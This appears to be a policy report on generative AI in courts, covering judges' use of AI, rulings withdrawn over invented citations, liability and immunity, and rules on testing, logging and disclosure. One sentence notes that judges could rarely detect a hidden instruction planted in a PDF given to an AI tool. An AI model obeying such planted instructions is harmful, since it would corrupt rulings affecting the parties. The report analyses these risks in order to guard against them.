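The categories overlap in practice. One judge who formally prohibits AI lets law clerks use Westlaw's tool for research, while another who encourages AI does not allow it to write orders. A third let law clerks try a research tool, then banned AI for case research and decisions after the team agreed that the risks outweighed the benefits. Bloomberg Law's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that Julien Neals, a New Jersey judge, banned AI in chambers after an intern's use of it led to a flawed opinion.

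Many judges require their staff to verify everything, but several told the researchers they did not know whether or how their staff used AI. A judge who believes a law clerk wrote a memo without AI may look for a clerk's typical mistakes rather than for invented cases.

Only 39 percent of the judges said their court administration had offered any training on AI, though about three quarters of those judges attended. It is unclear how much training improves checking. In Pakistan, targeted training made judges use JudgeGPT more, but Mehmood and colleagues do not report how many of its mistakes the judges caught.

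### Thirteen early adopters

The survey has little detail on how judges check output, so interviews are useful. The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* summarises hour-long interviews with 13 state and federal judges in 10 states in October and November 2025. The interviewers chose early adopters, and all 13 used generative AI. The interviews therefore show what interested judges do, but not how common those habits are.

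Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that many of the judges it covers had come across an invented case or a wrong description of a real one. Several had given up on AI for legal research because checking the results took as much time as the tool saved. They used it mainly for less risky work, such as planning training events and preparing speeches. Some had experimented with drafting opinions, but only after they had decided the case themselves. Deciding first should make the draft less likely to sway the outcome, though it could still influence the reasons.

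Several judges compared the AI to a judicial intern and gave it only questions to which they already knew the general answer. In *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, Schlegel advises judges to start this way and to read the record before using AI. A judge will notice a wrong answer quickly on a familiar question, but also needs the tool least there. Some judges in the Northwestern survey instead use AI as a starting point in areas of law they don't know well. This can save more time, but they are less likely to notice that an important exception is missing. A judge who catches every mistake on familiar questions may therefore trust the AI too much on unfamiliar ones.

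Amy Cyphert, a law professor who co-wrote the interview report, says in WVU Today's *WVU legal expert finds judges cautiously adopting AI while guarding human authority* (2026) that the judges want practical guidance, including on how to spot problems. Braswell already trains the staff in her chambers to distinguish high-risk from low-risk cases. She also set up an AI project that contains her court's rules and instructed it to cite a rule with every answer and flag questions it cannot answer, which makes its answers faster to check.

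### Posts and workloads

The interviewed judges worried that AI could eliminate the jobs of transcribers, clerks and recent law graduates. The studies do not show whether any court has cut posts because of AI. Neither the interviews nor the survey counted posts, and the trials provide little evidence either, since even the salary savings in the Pakistan study were only a calculation.

There are more signs that work has shifted to reviewing output, though the evidence again doesn't include staff numbers. Staff in Palm Beach County still check many of the documents that the docketing software processes, and Québec's court wants permanent staff for its AI agents, which would create work that did not exist before.

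Many courts also have more work than their staff can do. Thomson Reuters reports that 68 percent of American courts had staffing shortages last year, and nearly half of court professionals said they lacked the time to complete their work. Such courts may use any time saved to work through their backlog. A court could also cut posts without dismissing anyone by leaving vacancies unfilled. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), an evidence review by Holli Sargeant, expects automation to free staff for complex work with people, provided that AI supports professionals and does not displace them, but it does not establish that this condition is met. Legal Futures' *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* reports that Sargeant found plenty of evidence on efficiency but very little on whether AI helped people to obtain justice.

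To find out how a tool affects jobs, a court would have to count the posts of each kind, including vacancies, before and after introducing it, and record the hours staff spend on drafting and on checking. The hours matter because a research attorney who used to write five memos a week and now checks fifteen holds the same post but does different work.

### Learning to check without drafting

The change could matter most for junior staff. A research attorney learns what belongs in a memorandum partly by writing bad ones and having a judge point out what is missing. An attorney who has only edited AI drafts may get good at finding wrong page numbers but still not notice that an email is missing. One judge in the Northwestern survey noted that students who were undergraduates in 2025 will be law clerks in 2030. Cyphert worries that young lawyers who rely on AI for research or drafting may skip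 important steps in learning.

In the payment-date example, the final error rate would rise from 5.0 to 7.4 percent if the next generation of attorneys corrected only 30 percent of the tool's mistakes instead of 60. The court might not notice, because its staff would report fewer mistakes than before, and managers could conclude that the tool had improved.

This decline is plausible, but the surveys and interviews contain only opinions about it. Juniors who review many more files may instead learn to recognise patterns sooner, and they can ask a program to explain a rule at any hour. Another judge in the survey expects new law clerks with a good grasp of AI to spread its use in the courts. But a clerk who can get a good answer from a tool may not know the law well enough to see what the answer lacks. A proper test would follow two groups of new research attorneys for a few years, one that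 writes its own first drafts and one that starts from AI drafts, and then give both the same flawed memoranda to check.

For now, courts could keep doing some drafting by hand. One judge in the survey described a law clerk who wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases in the AI's memo were fake. The clerk was well placed to judge it because she had just done the research herself. Producing and comparing two memos takes longer than writing one by hand, so a court could not do it for every motion. But a junior attorney could do it for one motion in five and go through the differences with a senior colleague.

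## Who answers for a ruling prepared with AI

If a mistake in an AI draft gets past everyone who checks it, the ruling still goes out under a judge's name. Courts in England, the United States, Canada and Colombia hold the judge responsible for it. The judge may have to correct or explain the ruling, and a higher court may overturn it, but the judge will almost never have to pay for the harm it caused. The people who chose or built the tool may not have to answer to the parties.

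### Why a person has to decide

The law gives the power to decide a case to a particular person, who must hear both sides, give reasons and accept that a higher court may overturn the result. A program can write something that reads like reasons, but it has no legal power to decide and cannot be disciplined for deciding badly.

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan of the Cour supérieure du Québec explained why this power cannot pass to a program. A care home had claimed about $1.2 million from a public health authority before an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whom the parties choose instead of a judge. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because the home had missed a deadline in the contract. The home and its association asked the court to annul the award, partly because it cited articles and rulings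 that did not exist.

In Québec, a court cannot annul an arbitrator's award merely because it is wrong. Sheehan also rejected the argument that enforcing the deadline violated public policy, so the award would probably have stood if the arbitrator had justified the same result without AI. But the parties had picked this arbitrator from a list of ten and were entitled to that person's decision. According to *You Couldn't Make it Up*, a commentary in Administrative Law Matters, the only articles and rulings the arbitrator relied on were invented. Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had "abdicated his role of reviewing the outcome", in Daily Jus's translation, and annulled the award. The court might not have annulled it if the invented sources had concerned only a minor point.

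Much of this reasoning applies to judges too. Sheehan quoted a remark from an earlier judgment that people often discover their first impression was wrong when they try to write down reasons for it. In the oven dispute, a judge who has to explain in writing why the bakery's late letter defeats its claim may start to wonder what the supplier said after the phone call, but is less likely to ask if the reasons arrive already written. Sheehan also cited the principle that "he who decides must hear", because a party has not really had a hearing if somebody else makes the decision.

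How much help the decision-maker may accept is less clear. According to the University of Ottawa, Sheehan relied on guidelines co-written by its professor Karen Eltis, in holding that decision-makers cannot delegate reasoning or drafting to any person or program. Taken literally, that would forbid much of what research attorneys do in Los Angeles. But Sheehan expressly allowed help from researchers, clerks and translators, as long as the decision-maker remains responsible for the reasons and nobody else takes control of them.

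In a recent criminal case in Colombia, the defence found a draft conviction in the digital case file before the lawyers had made their closing arguments. The draft included an assessment of the evidence and an 18-year sentence, and it showed signs of AI use. El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* reports that the Supreme Court overturned a lower court's decision and upheld the defendant's rights to due process and an impartial trial. A draft written by a person at that stage would have raised the same doubt about whether the closing arguments could still change anything.

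### Consulting ChatGPT after the decision

In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), Colombia's Constitutional Court (Corte Constitucional) had already considered a judge's use of ChatGPT. A mother had used a *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting fundamental rights, to sue a health insurer over fees and transport for her autistic son's therapy. The appeal judge asked ChatGPT 3.5 legal questions about the health rights of autistic children and copied the questions and answers into the appeal ruling to "extend the arguments" for it.

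The Constitutional Court asked whether a judge or a program had decided the case, and whether the ruling was properly reasoned or rested on hallucinations and bias. It found no violation of due process because the judge had reached and justified the decision before using ChatGPT. It also called for national rules on AI in the courts. The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, which administers Colombia's courts, sent the judgment to judicial staff nationwide in September 2024 (*Circular PCSJC24-37*) and adopted guidelines that December.

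The Colombian test is sensible, but outsiders can rarely check the order in which a judge worked. In this case, the judge printed the exchange with ChatGPT in the ruling, so the higher court could read it. If the judge had paraphrased the answers without mentioning ChatGPT, the ruling would have looked like any other. In an optional checklist attached to their 2026 guidelines, the Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec ask judges whether they formed their own analysis before consulting a tool and kept a record of it. Such a record would give a judge some evidence if a party later questioned who had decided the case.

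### Guidance in England and the United States

The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (8 October 2025) makes judges "personally responsible for material which is produced in their name". The guidance also applies to their clerks, judicial assistants, legal advisers and other support staff. Judges whose staff use AI should discuss it with them and make sure they take steps to limit the risks. Staff working on a laptop from the courts service or the Ministry of Justice also need a service manager's approval to use AI.

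The guidance lists summarising as a potentially useful task for AI but does not recommend AI for legal analysis or for legal research that the judge cannot verify independently. It also has a much stricter rule, that judges "must always read the underlying documents". In the oven dispute, a judge who follows this rule will find the supplier's email, but the summary will save little time.

US federal guidance is weaker in form. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), which supports the federal courts, described its interim guidance in a letter to the Senate as "general, non-technical suggestions". The guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It recommends that users independently verify everything AI produces and use "extreme caution" if they use AI on novel legal questions.

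The American guidance reminds both the people who use AI and "those who approve the use of AI" that they are accountable for the work. Those who approve it could include a court executive who buys a drafting tool for fifty judges. The English guidance requires a manager's approval for some uses but does not make the manager answerable for the result.

Neither document gives parties a new right to sue. "Personally responsible" means that a judge cannot blame the tool or a judicial assistant. The Québec guidelines are the most explicit, stating that no error can be attributed to the tool.

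### Two drafts that skipped review

Two US federal judges had to withdraw rulings in the summer of 2025 after their staff used AI. Both explained what had happened in letters that the Administrative Office forwarded to Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Neals (2025) concerns a securities lawsuit against the company CorMedix. Wingate (2025) concerns a temporary restraining order, which paused a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public schools until the court could consider the case properly.

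| | Neals, New Jersey | Wingate, Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the ruling | 30 June 2025 | 20 July 2025 |
| Who used AI | Law school intern | Law clerk |
| Tool and purpose | ChatGPT, for legal research | Perplexity, to draft from public court documents |
| Chambers rule on AI at the time | Unwritten ban | — |
| Check that staff skipped | Several levels of review, with citation-checking software | Several levels of review, with citation-checking software |
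| Who pointed out the errors | Defendants' lawyers, 22 days later | Defendants' lawyers, within three days |
| What changed | Written ban, stricter review | Review by a second law clerk, printed copies of all cited cases |

According to Grassley (2025), the defendants' lawyers in the CorMedix case said the opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they had never made, quoted passages that were not in the cited rulings, and misstated how some cases had ended. A check that only confirms that a cited case exists would miss false quotations and misstated outcomes.

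Both judges describe the missing review as a bigger problem than the use of AI. Neals calls the release "human error", and Wingate blames "a lapse in human oversight". Each writes, in nearly identical words, that staff docketed an early draft that should never have been docketed. Their view is fair, since an invented quotation in an unpublished draft harms nobody. But The Washington Times (2025) reports that both judges had signed the rulings, and neither judge explains in his letter how his signature got onto an unreviewed draft.

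The new safeguards only partly match what went wrong. Neals already banned AI research and drafting, but the intern broke the ban without telling anyone. Putting the ban in writing makes it clearer, but will not stop someone from ignoring it or a draft from skipping review. The printed cases Wingate now requires should expose an invented precedent, because nobody can print it from the legal database Westlaw. They would not expose a mistake about the parties or the evidence, which was also a risk because the law clerk had used Perplexity to summarize the case documents. The second law clerk could catch such a mistake by comparing the draft with those documents. As a further safeguard, the docketing system could reject any opinion until the judge has approved that exact version.

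Wingate first called the errors "clerical". In the letter, he explains that he meant a failure to confirm certain information, not errors in the core legal reasoning or the outcome. A court can correct a clerical error without reconsidering the case, but if an order misstates the facts, the judge has to reconsider the outcome to know whether the mistake affected it.

Neither judge appears to have faced more than embarrassment and a senator's questions. Neals wrote that he had taken "appropriate action" over the intern's conduct, and Wingate said the same about the law clerk. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, the senator asked both judges to put the original rulings back on the docket. Wingate declined because other people might cite the order. Neals also kept the faulty opinion out of public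 view, though the clerk's office has a copy.

### The Québec fraud judgment

A more serious example may come from the Superior Court of Québec, where a judge ordered the defendants in a commercial fraud case to pay more than $120 million. The defendants have appealed and allege that the judgment cites Supreme Court of Canada rulings that do not exist. National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?* reports that nobody has confirmed the use of AI. The Court of Appeal does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

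The Court of Appeal may not need to settle the question about AI. Unlike an arbitrator's award, a judgment can be appealed for errors of law, and an invented precedent cannot support it, whether the precedent came from a program or a person. The appeal judges could find that real precedents lead to the same result, or overturn the judgment.

The source of the citations would matter more if the defendants argued that the judge had not made the decision. A court could then apply the reasoning about the arbitrator in Sheehan, which the same Superior Court issued about a month after the press first reported on the fraud judgment. The defendants would have difficulty obtaining evidence. Administrative Law Matters suggests that hallucinations in a decision may justify lifting the secrecy of deliberations and asking the decision-maker for an explanation and the prompts. That may work for arbitrators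 and tribunals, but Canadian law protects judges' deliberations much more strongly.

### Appeals, immunity and contracts

A party who loses because of an AI error has different options against each person or organisation involved:

| Who | What can happen after an error | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Correction, appeal, misconduct complaint | Immunity from claims for damages |
| Law clerk, research attorney or judicial assistant | Discipline by the court or a professional body | The party rarely sees their work |
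| Court clerk | Correction of the register, discipline by the court | Legal protection of officials varies |
| Court administration | Complaint, official inquiry, sometimes a claim against the state | Limits on suing the state |
| Vendor | Repair, refund or termination under the contract | The party has no contract with the vendor |

An appeal is usually the most useful remedy because it can change the result. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), Georgia's Court of Appeals set aside a divorce order that relied on two fictitious cases. The husband's lawyer had prepared the order and the trial judge had signed it. But the wife had to notice the problem and go to a higher court. A defendant who never hears of a default judgment, or cannot afford a lawyer, may miss the deadline for an appeal.

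A misconduct complaint against a judge can lead to a reprimand, but the people who handle such complaints generally refuse to reconsider whether a ruling was right. A complaint that a judge signed drafts without reading them would stand a better chance than a complaint about one wrong citation, because it concerns the judge's conduct.

Judicial immunity prevents people from suing judges for damages over their judicial acts, even when the decisions are very bad. In 1971, an Indiana judge approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised, without a hearing or a lawyer for the girl. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that the daughter could not sue the judge. The usual justification is that half the parties in court lose, and judges could not decide freely if they feared a lawsuit from each of them. American law makes exceptions for non-judicial acts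 and for cases where the judge had no jurisdiction at all.

Signing an order is a judicial act, so immunity would almost certainly protect an American judge who signed an AI draft without reading it. Choosing software for a court is probably an administrative act. In *Forrester v. White* (1988), the Supreme Court refused full immunity to a judge who had dismissed a probation officer, because managing staff is administrative work. A presiding judge who approves a faulty tool for a whole court might therefore have less protection than the judges who rely on it, although a party would still need a legal ground for suing.

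The protection of court staff from lawsuits also depends on what they do. American law clerks who help a judge decide generally share the judge's immunity. But in *Antoine v. Byers & Anderson* (1993), the Supreme Court refused full immunity to a court reporter who had failed to deliver a trial transcript, because reporters are supposed to record what people say, without exercising a judge's discretion. A company that supplies transcription software might be denied full immunity for the same reason. By that logic, a vendor whose program drafts rulings could claim more protection because it shares in the judge's work, although its mistakes could do more harm. No American court appears to have decided this.

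Some countries make the state pay instead. Under Colombia's law on the administration of justice, a person can claim compensation from the state for a judicial error, but normally only after using the available appeals. The state can then try to recover the money from a judge who acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Whether copying an unchecked answer from ChatGPT amounts to gross negligence would probably depend on what the judge knew about ChatGPT's errors. Judges will find it harder to plead ignorance now that every court in the country has received T-323.

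Losano (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural*, asks whether the judge who signs an AI-written ruling or the program's creator should answer for an error in it. A vendor's liability depends mainly on its contract with the court. Suppose Learned Hand's program had left the supplier's email out of the oven summary, and the bakery had lost a $2 million claim. The bakery would have no contract with the vendor, and the court, which does have one, would have lost almost nothing. Software contracts also commonly cap the vendor's liability at the fees the customer has paid. In Los Angeles, such a cap would be about $314,000, even if the same fault had affected a hundred rulings.

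New European Union product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They will rarely help a party in the bakery's position because they cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. A court's contract with its vendor could still protect parties indirectly by requiring the vendor to announce model changes in advance, correct faults by a set date, and help find every other case that a fault may have affected. Finding those cases would help most parties more than a refund to the court would.

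### Blame without control

Judges and staff may take the blame for a mistake they had little chance to prevent. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued in 2019 that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, protecting the system and the organisations behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot switched off when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane themselves. Much of the blame went to them, although automation had left them with little practice at flying manually.

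A court could put a judge in this position by raising the workload. Suppose a judge has 40 hours a week for ten motions, each with a 100-page file. At 90 seconds a page, reading a file takes two and a half hours, which leaves an hour and a half to hear the lawyers and write. If the court then introduces AI summaries and assigns 20 motions a week, the judge has two hours for each, less than the reading alone takes. A judge who relies on a summary and misses an email is at fault under the English rule on reading the underlying documents, even though the court's managers set a workload that made the rule impossible to follow.

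The judge may also lack information, such as which pages a search tool retrieved or that the vendor replaced the model last week. The Québec guidelines require judges to verify all AI output and acknowledge that this may cancel out the time saved. In Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), Dmitry Shniger complains that the guidelines also require judges to verify the parties' documents before giving them to a tool, but don't adequately explain how. The guidelines do mention checking a document's content, origin and format, but few judges could find a hidden instruction in a PDF without technical help.

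Elish's argument does not excuse Neals and Wingate. Nobody forced either judge's chambers to release a draft before the review, and a judge can insist on seeing the final version of every ruling. The argument applies somewhat better to the people below them. The intern broke a rule and deserved some criticism, but had no power over the review process. Bloomberg Law reported that Neals blamed the intern for the mistakes, and that other judges and law professors argued courts would gain more by embracing AI than by banning it.

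Judges usually have more control than the pilots did. They can refuse to use a tool, postpone a ruling or read the file again, while the pilots had only minutes, so it is reasonable to keep judges responsible for what they sign. A research attorney with four minutes for each default judgment has far less choice. If the court's managers set that pace and buy a tool to maintain it, they should answer for the errors that follow. The American guidance on people who approve AI use gives some support for this.

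### Where the comparison with law clerks fails

Judges can argue that they have always answered for work they did not do themselves. A judge who signs a law clerk's draft cannot excuse an error on appeal by saying that the clerk misread the statute. On this view, the judge is equally responsible for a draft prepared with AI, and needs no more control over a program than over a law clerk.

The reply rebuts the idea that AI creates a gap in responsibility, because somebody has signed the ruling and a higher court can overturn it. It is less convincing as evidence that judges can control what they sign. The traditional arrangement makes a judge answer for a mistake without ensuring that the judge will find it. Neals's chambers had a ban, several levels of review and a judge responsible for everything, but an intern's ChatGPT research still reached the docket.

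A judge also has more ways to influence a law clerk than a program. The judge usually chooses the clerk, sees months of work and can give harder cases to the clerk who handles them best. The clerk wants a good reference and may lose a career over an invented citation, while a program has no such reason to be careful. Its vendor wants to keep the contract, but the judge who finds the mistake may have no say in whether the court renews it. If the vendor replaces the model, the judge's experience with the old version may also become a poor guide to the new one, as the Québec court found when it had to retest all nine agents after an update.

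A shared program's mistakes are also harder to trace than a law clerk's. A judge whose clerk has misunderstood a deadline for a year can go back through perhaps 40 memos. If a shared program has made the same mistake in 50 judges' cases, it could be in 2,000 memos, and no single judge can find them all. The Vernier article on the Canadian Judicial Council's new guidelines reports that they cover evaluating tools before courts deploy them and monitoring them continuously afterwards. This gives court administrations a part in preventing such mistakes, but it does not by itself reopen a closed case.

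Appeals could also become less reliable if trial and appeal judges used the same program. Today, an appeal judge's law clerk reads the file separately and may notice what the trial judge's law clerk missed. If both courts relied on one program's summaries, both might omit the supplier's email. The appeal judges would be fully responsible for their ruling too, but the bakery would not get a second independent reading of its file. An appeal court could reduce this risk by having a person read the record first, or by using a tool built on a different model, although different models can still overlook the same page.

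## Testing, disclosure and records

When an AI program contributes to a mistaken ruling, holding the judge responsible does little to stop the program from repeating the mistake in another courtroom. Only an institution can switch a program off, record which version wrote a memorandum, or test the program before fifty judges use it. Courts have so far written more rules about how judges may use AI than about how to measure and record what it does.

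### The English judiciary's position statement

On 9 October 2026, the judiciary of England and Wales published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued by Sir Colin Birss, its lead judge for AI. The statement guides the senior judges who work with HMCTS and the Ministry of Justice on adopting AI, while the October 2025 guidance advises individual judges. In the new statement, the judiciary promises "strict safeguards and robust testing".

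Scottish Legal News' *England* summarises the main limit. AI may support a judge but may not determine the outcome of a case or displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion. The other rules control which tools reach judges and what judges do with the output:

| Rule | Failure it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The responsible judge reviews, verifies and approves every output | Invented citations, misquoted evidence | Facts the output leaves out |
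| Judges use approved tools only | Use of consumer chatbots with unknown data handling | Misuse of an approved tool |
| Data stays in the UK, with business-grade protection | Leaks of case material | Wrong answers |
| Web access is off | Case details escaping in a search, unreliable pages entering an answer | Outdated law in the model's training |
| A steering group assesses each new product or use | A transcription tool that starts to summarise evidence without anyone assessing the change | Faults that appear after launch |
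| Judges and staff can escalate concerns | A fault that only one courtroom knows about | Errors nobody notices |

The lead AI judge chairs the steering group, which considers legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues. The group sensibly assesses new uses as well as new products. According to New Law Journal, all judges have a secure version of Microsoft Copilot, and the judiciary also has a system that HMCTS and the ministry developed. Copilot can correct a sentence or summarise a witness's evidence, so approving only the product would leave each judge to work out which uses are acceptable.

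The judiciary based the statement partly on pilots in controlled settings, starting with work it considered lower-risk. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, lists summarising, transcription, redaction, accessible writing, chronologies, document analysis and administrative tasks. The pilots tested how reliable the output was and how much human checking it needed. Courts need these measurements, but the judiciary does not appear to have published them. The statement makes judges' review a central safeguard, but without the results outsiders cannot tell how many errors judges caught in the pilots.

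Treating summaries and chronologies as lower-risk is also questionable. A program that leaves the supplier's email out of a summary of the oven dispute has in effect assessed that evidence, a task the statement reserves for the judge.

### Classifying tools by risk

A court cannot test a spelling checker as thoroughly as a program that drafts rulings, so it must classify tools before testing them. Classification can identify tools bought as office software but then used to shape decisions.

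The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems. Under point 8 of Annex III, these include systems intended to help a judicial authority with "researching and interpreting facts and the law" and with applying the law to a particular set of facts. The point also covers systems that other people, such as research attorneys, use on the authority's behalf. Recital 61, in the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes "purely ancillary administrative activities" that do not affect the administration of justice in individual cases, such as anonymising judgments and communication between staff.

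Article 6 also exempts a listed system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves something a person has already finished, or only prepares for a person's assessment. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, and a provider that relies on it must document its reasons. Recital 53 gives file handling, including indexing and searching, as an example of preparation. This is hard to reconcile with Annex III, because searching a case file for proof of a payment date is also research into the facts.

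The table shows how these rules apply to three tools. The Default Assistant is American, so its entry shows how they would apply if a court in the EU adopted it.

| Tool | Task | Probable class |
|---|---|---|
| JANO | Removes names from judgments | Not high-risk |
| OLGA | Groups diesel appeals and calculates whether any damage remains | Grouping arguable, calculation high-risk |
| Default Assistant | Recommends whether a file satisfies each legal requirement | High-risk |

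JANO is the easy case because the recital mentions anonymisation. OLGA's list of appeals with the same engine looks like indexing, but the calculation applies a legal rule to one buyer's case. A fixed formula would not count as AI by itself, but this one relies on values that OLGA extracted from the documents. The Default Assistant applies the law to the facts of a case when it answers "Satisfied", even though a person makes the final decision. Its provider would have a better argument for an exemption if the tool highlighted payment dates without making a recommendation.

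Providers of high-risk systems must test their accuracy and build in automatic logging. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. It does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A court could still give its staff four minutes per file, even if the tool had clear warnings and a stop button.

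Under the Act, these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, so European courts have about a year left to prepare. The Act gives public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

Brazil already has binding rules for AI in courts. The National Justice Council (CNJ, 2025) adopted Resolution 615 after a three-day public hearing. According to Ferrari and colleagues, one of whom helped write the resolution, it sorts AI tools into three levels of risk. *Anexo da Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) lists assessing evidence and its weight among the high-risk uses. Courts must audit high-risk tools periodically and document them from development to deactivation. They must also register every AI tool on a national platform, Sinapses, which lets the council see when several courts depend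 on the same tool. The resolution allows AI to summarise documents and help with drafting, provided that a person reviews the text before it enters a ruling.

International guidelines are broader and not binding. UNESCO's December 2025 guidelines for courts set out general principles such as human oversight and auditability. Under the Council of Europe's 2018 ethical charter, legal professionals should be able to review the data behind a result and remain free to depart from it. In the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*, an Australian comparison of court guidelines, the entries for Brazil and Canada both leave the decision with the judge. Guidelines agree much less on how to test a tool. The *Judiciary AI Policy* (2026), which appears on the Africa Jurists website, is more specific about timing and defines an impact assessment that a judiciary conducts before deployment. The assessment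 covers judicial independence, fairness, privacy and access to justice.

### Tests and contracts

Closed cases are the safest place to test a risky tool. Los Angeles says it uses only motions it has already decided, and HMCTS promises to start small and "test, learn, then grow". A small test can expose frequent mistakes, but may easily miss rare ones. If a program omits a decisive document in a share p of files, the chance that a test of n files reveals no such omission is

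(1 − p)^n

If a program fails in 1 percent of files, a test of 100 files has a 37 percent chance of showing no failures. The court would need to test about 300 files to reduce that chance to 5 percent. If each file has 100 pages and a research attorney needs 90 seconds a page, reading all 300 files would take 750 hours, or nearly 19 weeks of full-time work.

A quicker test, which takes minutes per file, is to check whether the program mentions a document that the court knows to be important. Staff could choose rulings that depended on a single exhibit, or add an invented email to a closed file. The test does not reveal omissions that nobody thought to look for, so the court would still have to read some files in full.

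A language model may have been trained on the published ruling in a case used for testing, and its summary could then emphasise the right exhibit because its training data included the outcome. A court can avoid this by testing with cases whose rulings were never published or were issued after the model's training ended.

Another risk is that a contract allows more than the court has promised the public. Procurement terms can prevent this. The Los Angeles contract permits tests on live cases. Samantha Jessner, who chairs the court's technology advisory committee, told CalMatters that ethical limits keep judges out of contract negotiations. Those limits make sense for prices and the choice of vendor, but the judges responsible for the rulings could still review a technical annex. The annex could require new approval for each use, give the court a copy of the logs, and allow the court to publish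 test results and let outsiders repeat the tests.

California's statewide rule on generative AI does not cover procurement, benchmarking, record-keeping or annual reviews. Its drafters received suggestions on these topics but left them out in 2025 because the invitation to comment had not expressly covered them. The drafters promised to consider the suggestions.

### Access, logs and the power to suspend

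CADE's *New York courts adopt interim policy on AI use* reports that judges and staff may use only tools that the court system's technology division has approved, and that all employees must have training. Even public court records count as confidential for AI use, because a court may later seal the case. This is a sensible precaution, since nobody can reliably withdraw a document from an outside company's system.

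Courts are better prepared for reports of leaks than for reports of wrong answers. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), which announced the October guidance, tells judges to report accidental disclosures as data incidents. An omitted email is not a disclosure, so it falls outside that category. The new English route for escalating concerns could fill this gap if judges and staff also use it to report mistakes they corrected in time, which can alert a court to a problem before it causes harm.

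Logs make such reports more useful. Suppose a court discovers on 20 May that a program has been miscalculating one filing deadline since an update on 4 May. The program has written 1,200 memos since then. If the logs record the version and the type of motion, staff can find the 140 memos that involve this deadline and recheck them in about 47 hours, at 20 minutes each. Without logs, they would have to search all 1,200 or rely on the parties to notice the errors.

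The EU's AI Act requires courts that use high-risk systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Six months is too short for many cases, since an appeal can take well over a year. Courts should keep the logs for as long as they keep the case file.

Logs can conflict with the confidentiality of judges' questions. The Québec court protected that confidentiality so fully that nobody could search the conversations for errors. A court could avoid this problem by dividing the log. Technical staff would see the time, the version and the list of documents, while the questions and answers would stay sealed unless a judge reported a fault or an appeal court asked for them.

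A court also needs someone with the power to suspend a tool, and a way to work without it. The AI Act will require users of a high-risk system to suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers people's rights. But a court that has doubled its judges' workloads because AI summaries save time cannot easily switch the summaries off. Before introducing a tool, a court should decide who can suspend it, which errors justify doing so, and which cases would wait while staff return to manual work.

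### California's disclosure rule

The controls described so far do not let the parties know that a court has used AI in their case. California is one of the few places with a statewide rule on disclosing it. The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) required every court that does not prohibit generative AI to adopt a policy by 15 December 2025. If the final version of a work provided to the public "consists entirely of generative AI outputs", the policy must require a label or statement that identifies the system and describes how the court used it.

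The first draft went further, requiring disclosure when AI had produced a "substantial portion" of the final version. According to the task force's report, published with the Judicial Council of California's *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2025), 12 of the 19 comments asked for different disclosure provisions. Some commenters wanted courts to disclose any use of AI, while others wanted disclosure to be optional. Many asked what "substantial" meant, and one asked whether it meant a percentage of the text or an important part, however short. The task force considered it too early to define the term, so it chose "entirely" instead and promised to revisit the question once it knew more about how courts use AI.

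The rule covers court staff for any task, but judges only for work outside their "adjudicative role", which it does not define. For judges deciding cases, a separate standard merely advises that they "should consider whether to disclose" AI use in content for the public. The rule and the standard would probably apply to common documents like this:

| Document | Notice to the public |
|---|---|
| A court chatbot's answer about filing fees | Required |
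| A research memo for the judge, written entirely by AI | Not required, since the public does not receive it |
| A tentative ruling drafted with AI and edited by a research attorney | Not required |
| A tentative ruling that a judge has AI write and publishes unedited | The judge should consider it |

The task force thought judicial ethics probably already forbid the last of these. It also admitted that courts may struggle to tell which provision applies if a staff attorney writes part of a ruling.

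The policies in Los Angeles and Riverside require disclosure only if AI wrote the whole document, according to CalMatters, although the state rule lets courts demand more. Los Angeles requires judges to edit any AI draft, and the edited ruling needs no disclosure because it is no longer entirely AI output. Riverside's research memos stay inside the court. The tool's main uses in both courts therefore require no disclosure, even if the courts move from testing the tool to using it routinely.

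A late change also weakened the duty to check AI output. The draft had required people to review whether AI material was complete as well as accurate. The task force deleted "complete" and "incomplete" to make it possible to tell whether someone had complied. Courts must now take reasonable steps to verify accuracy and correct errors, but the rule does not mention omissions. A research attorney who checked every sentence of the oven summary but never found the email could argue that they had complied.

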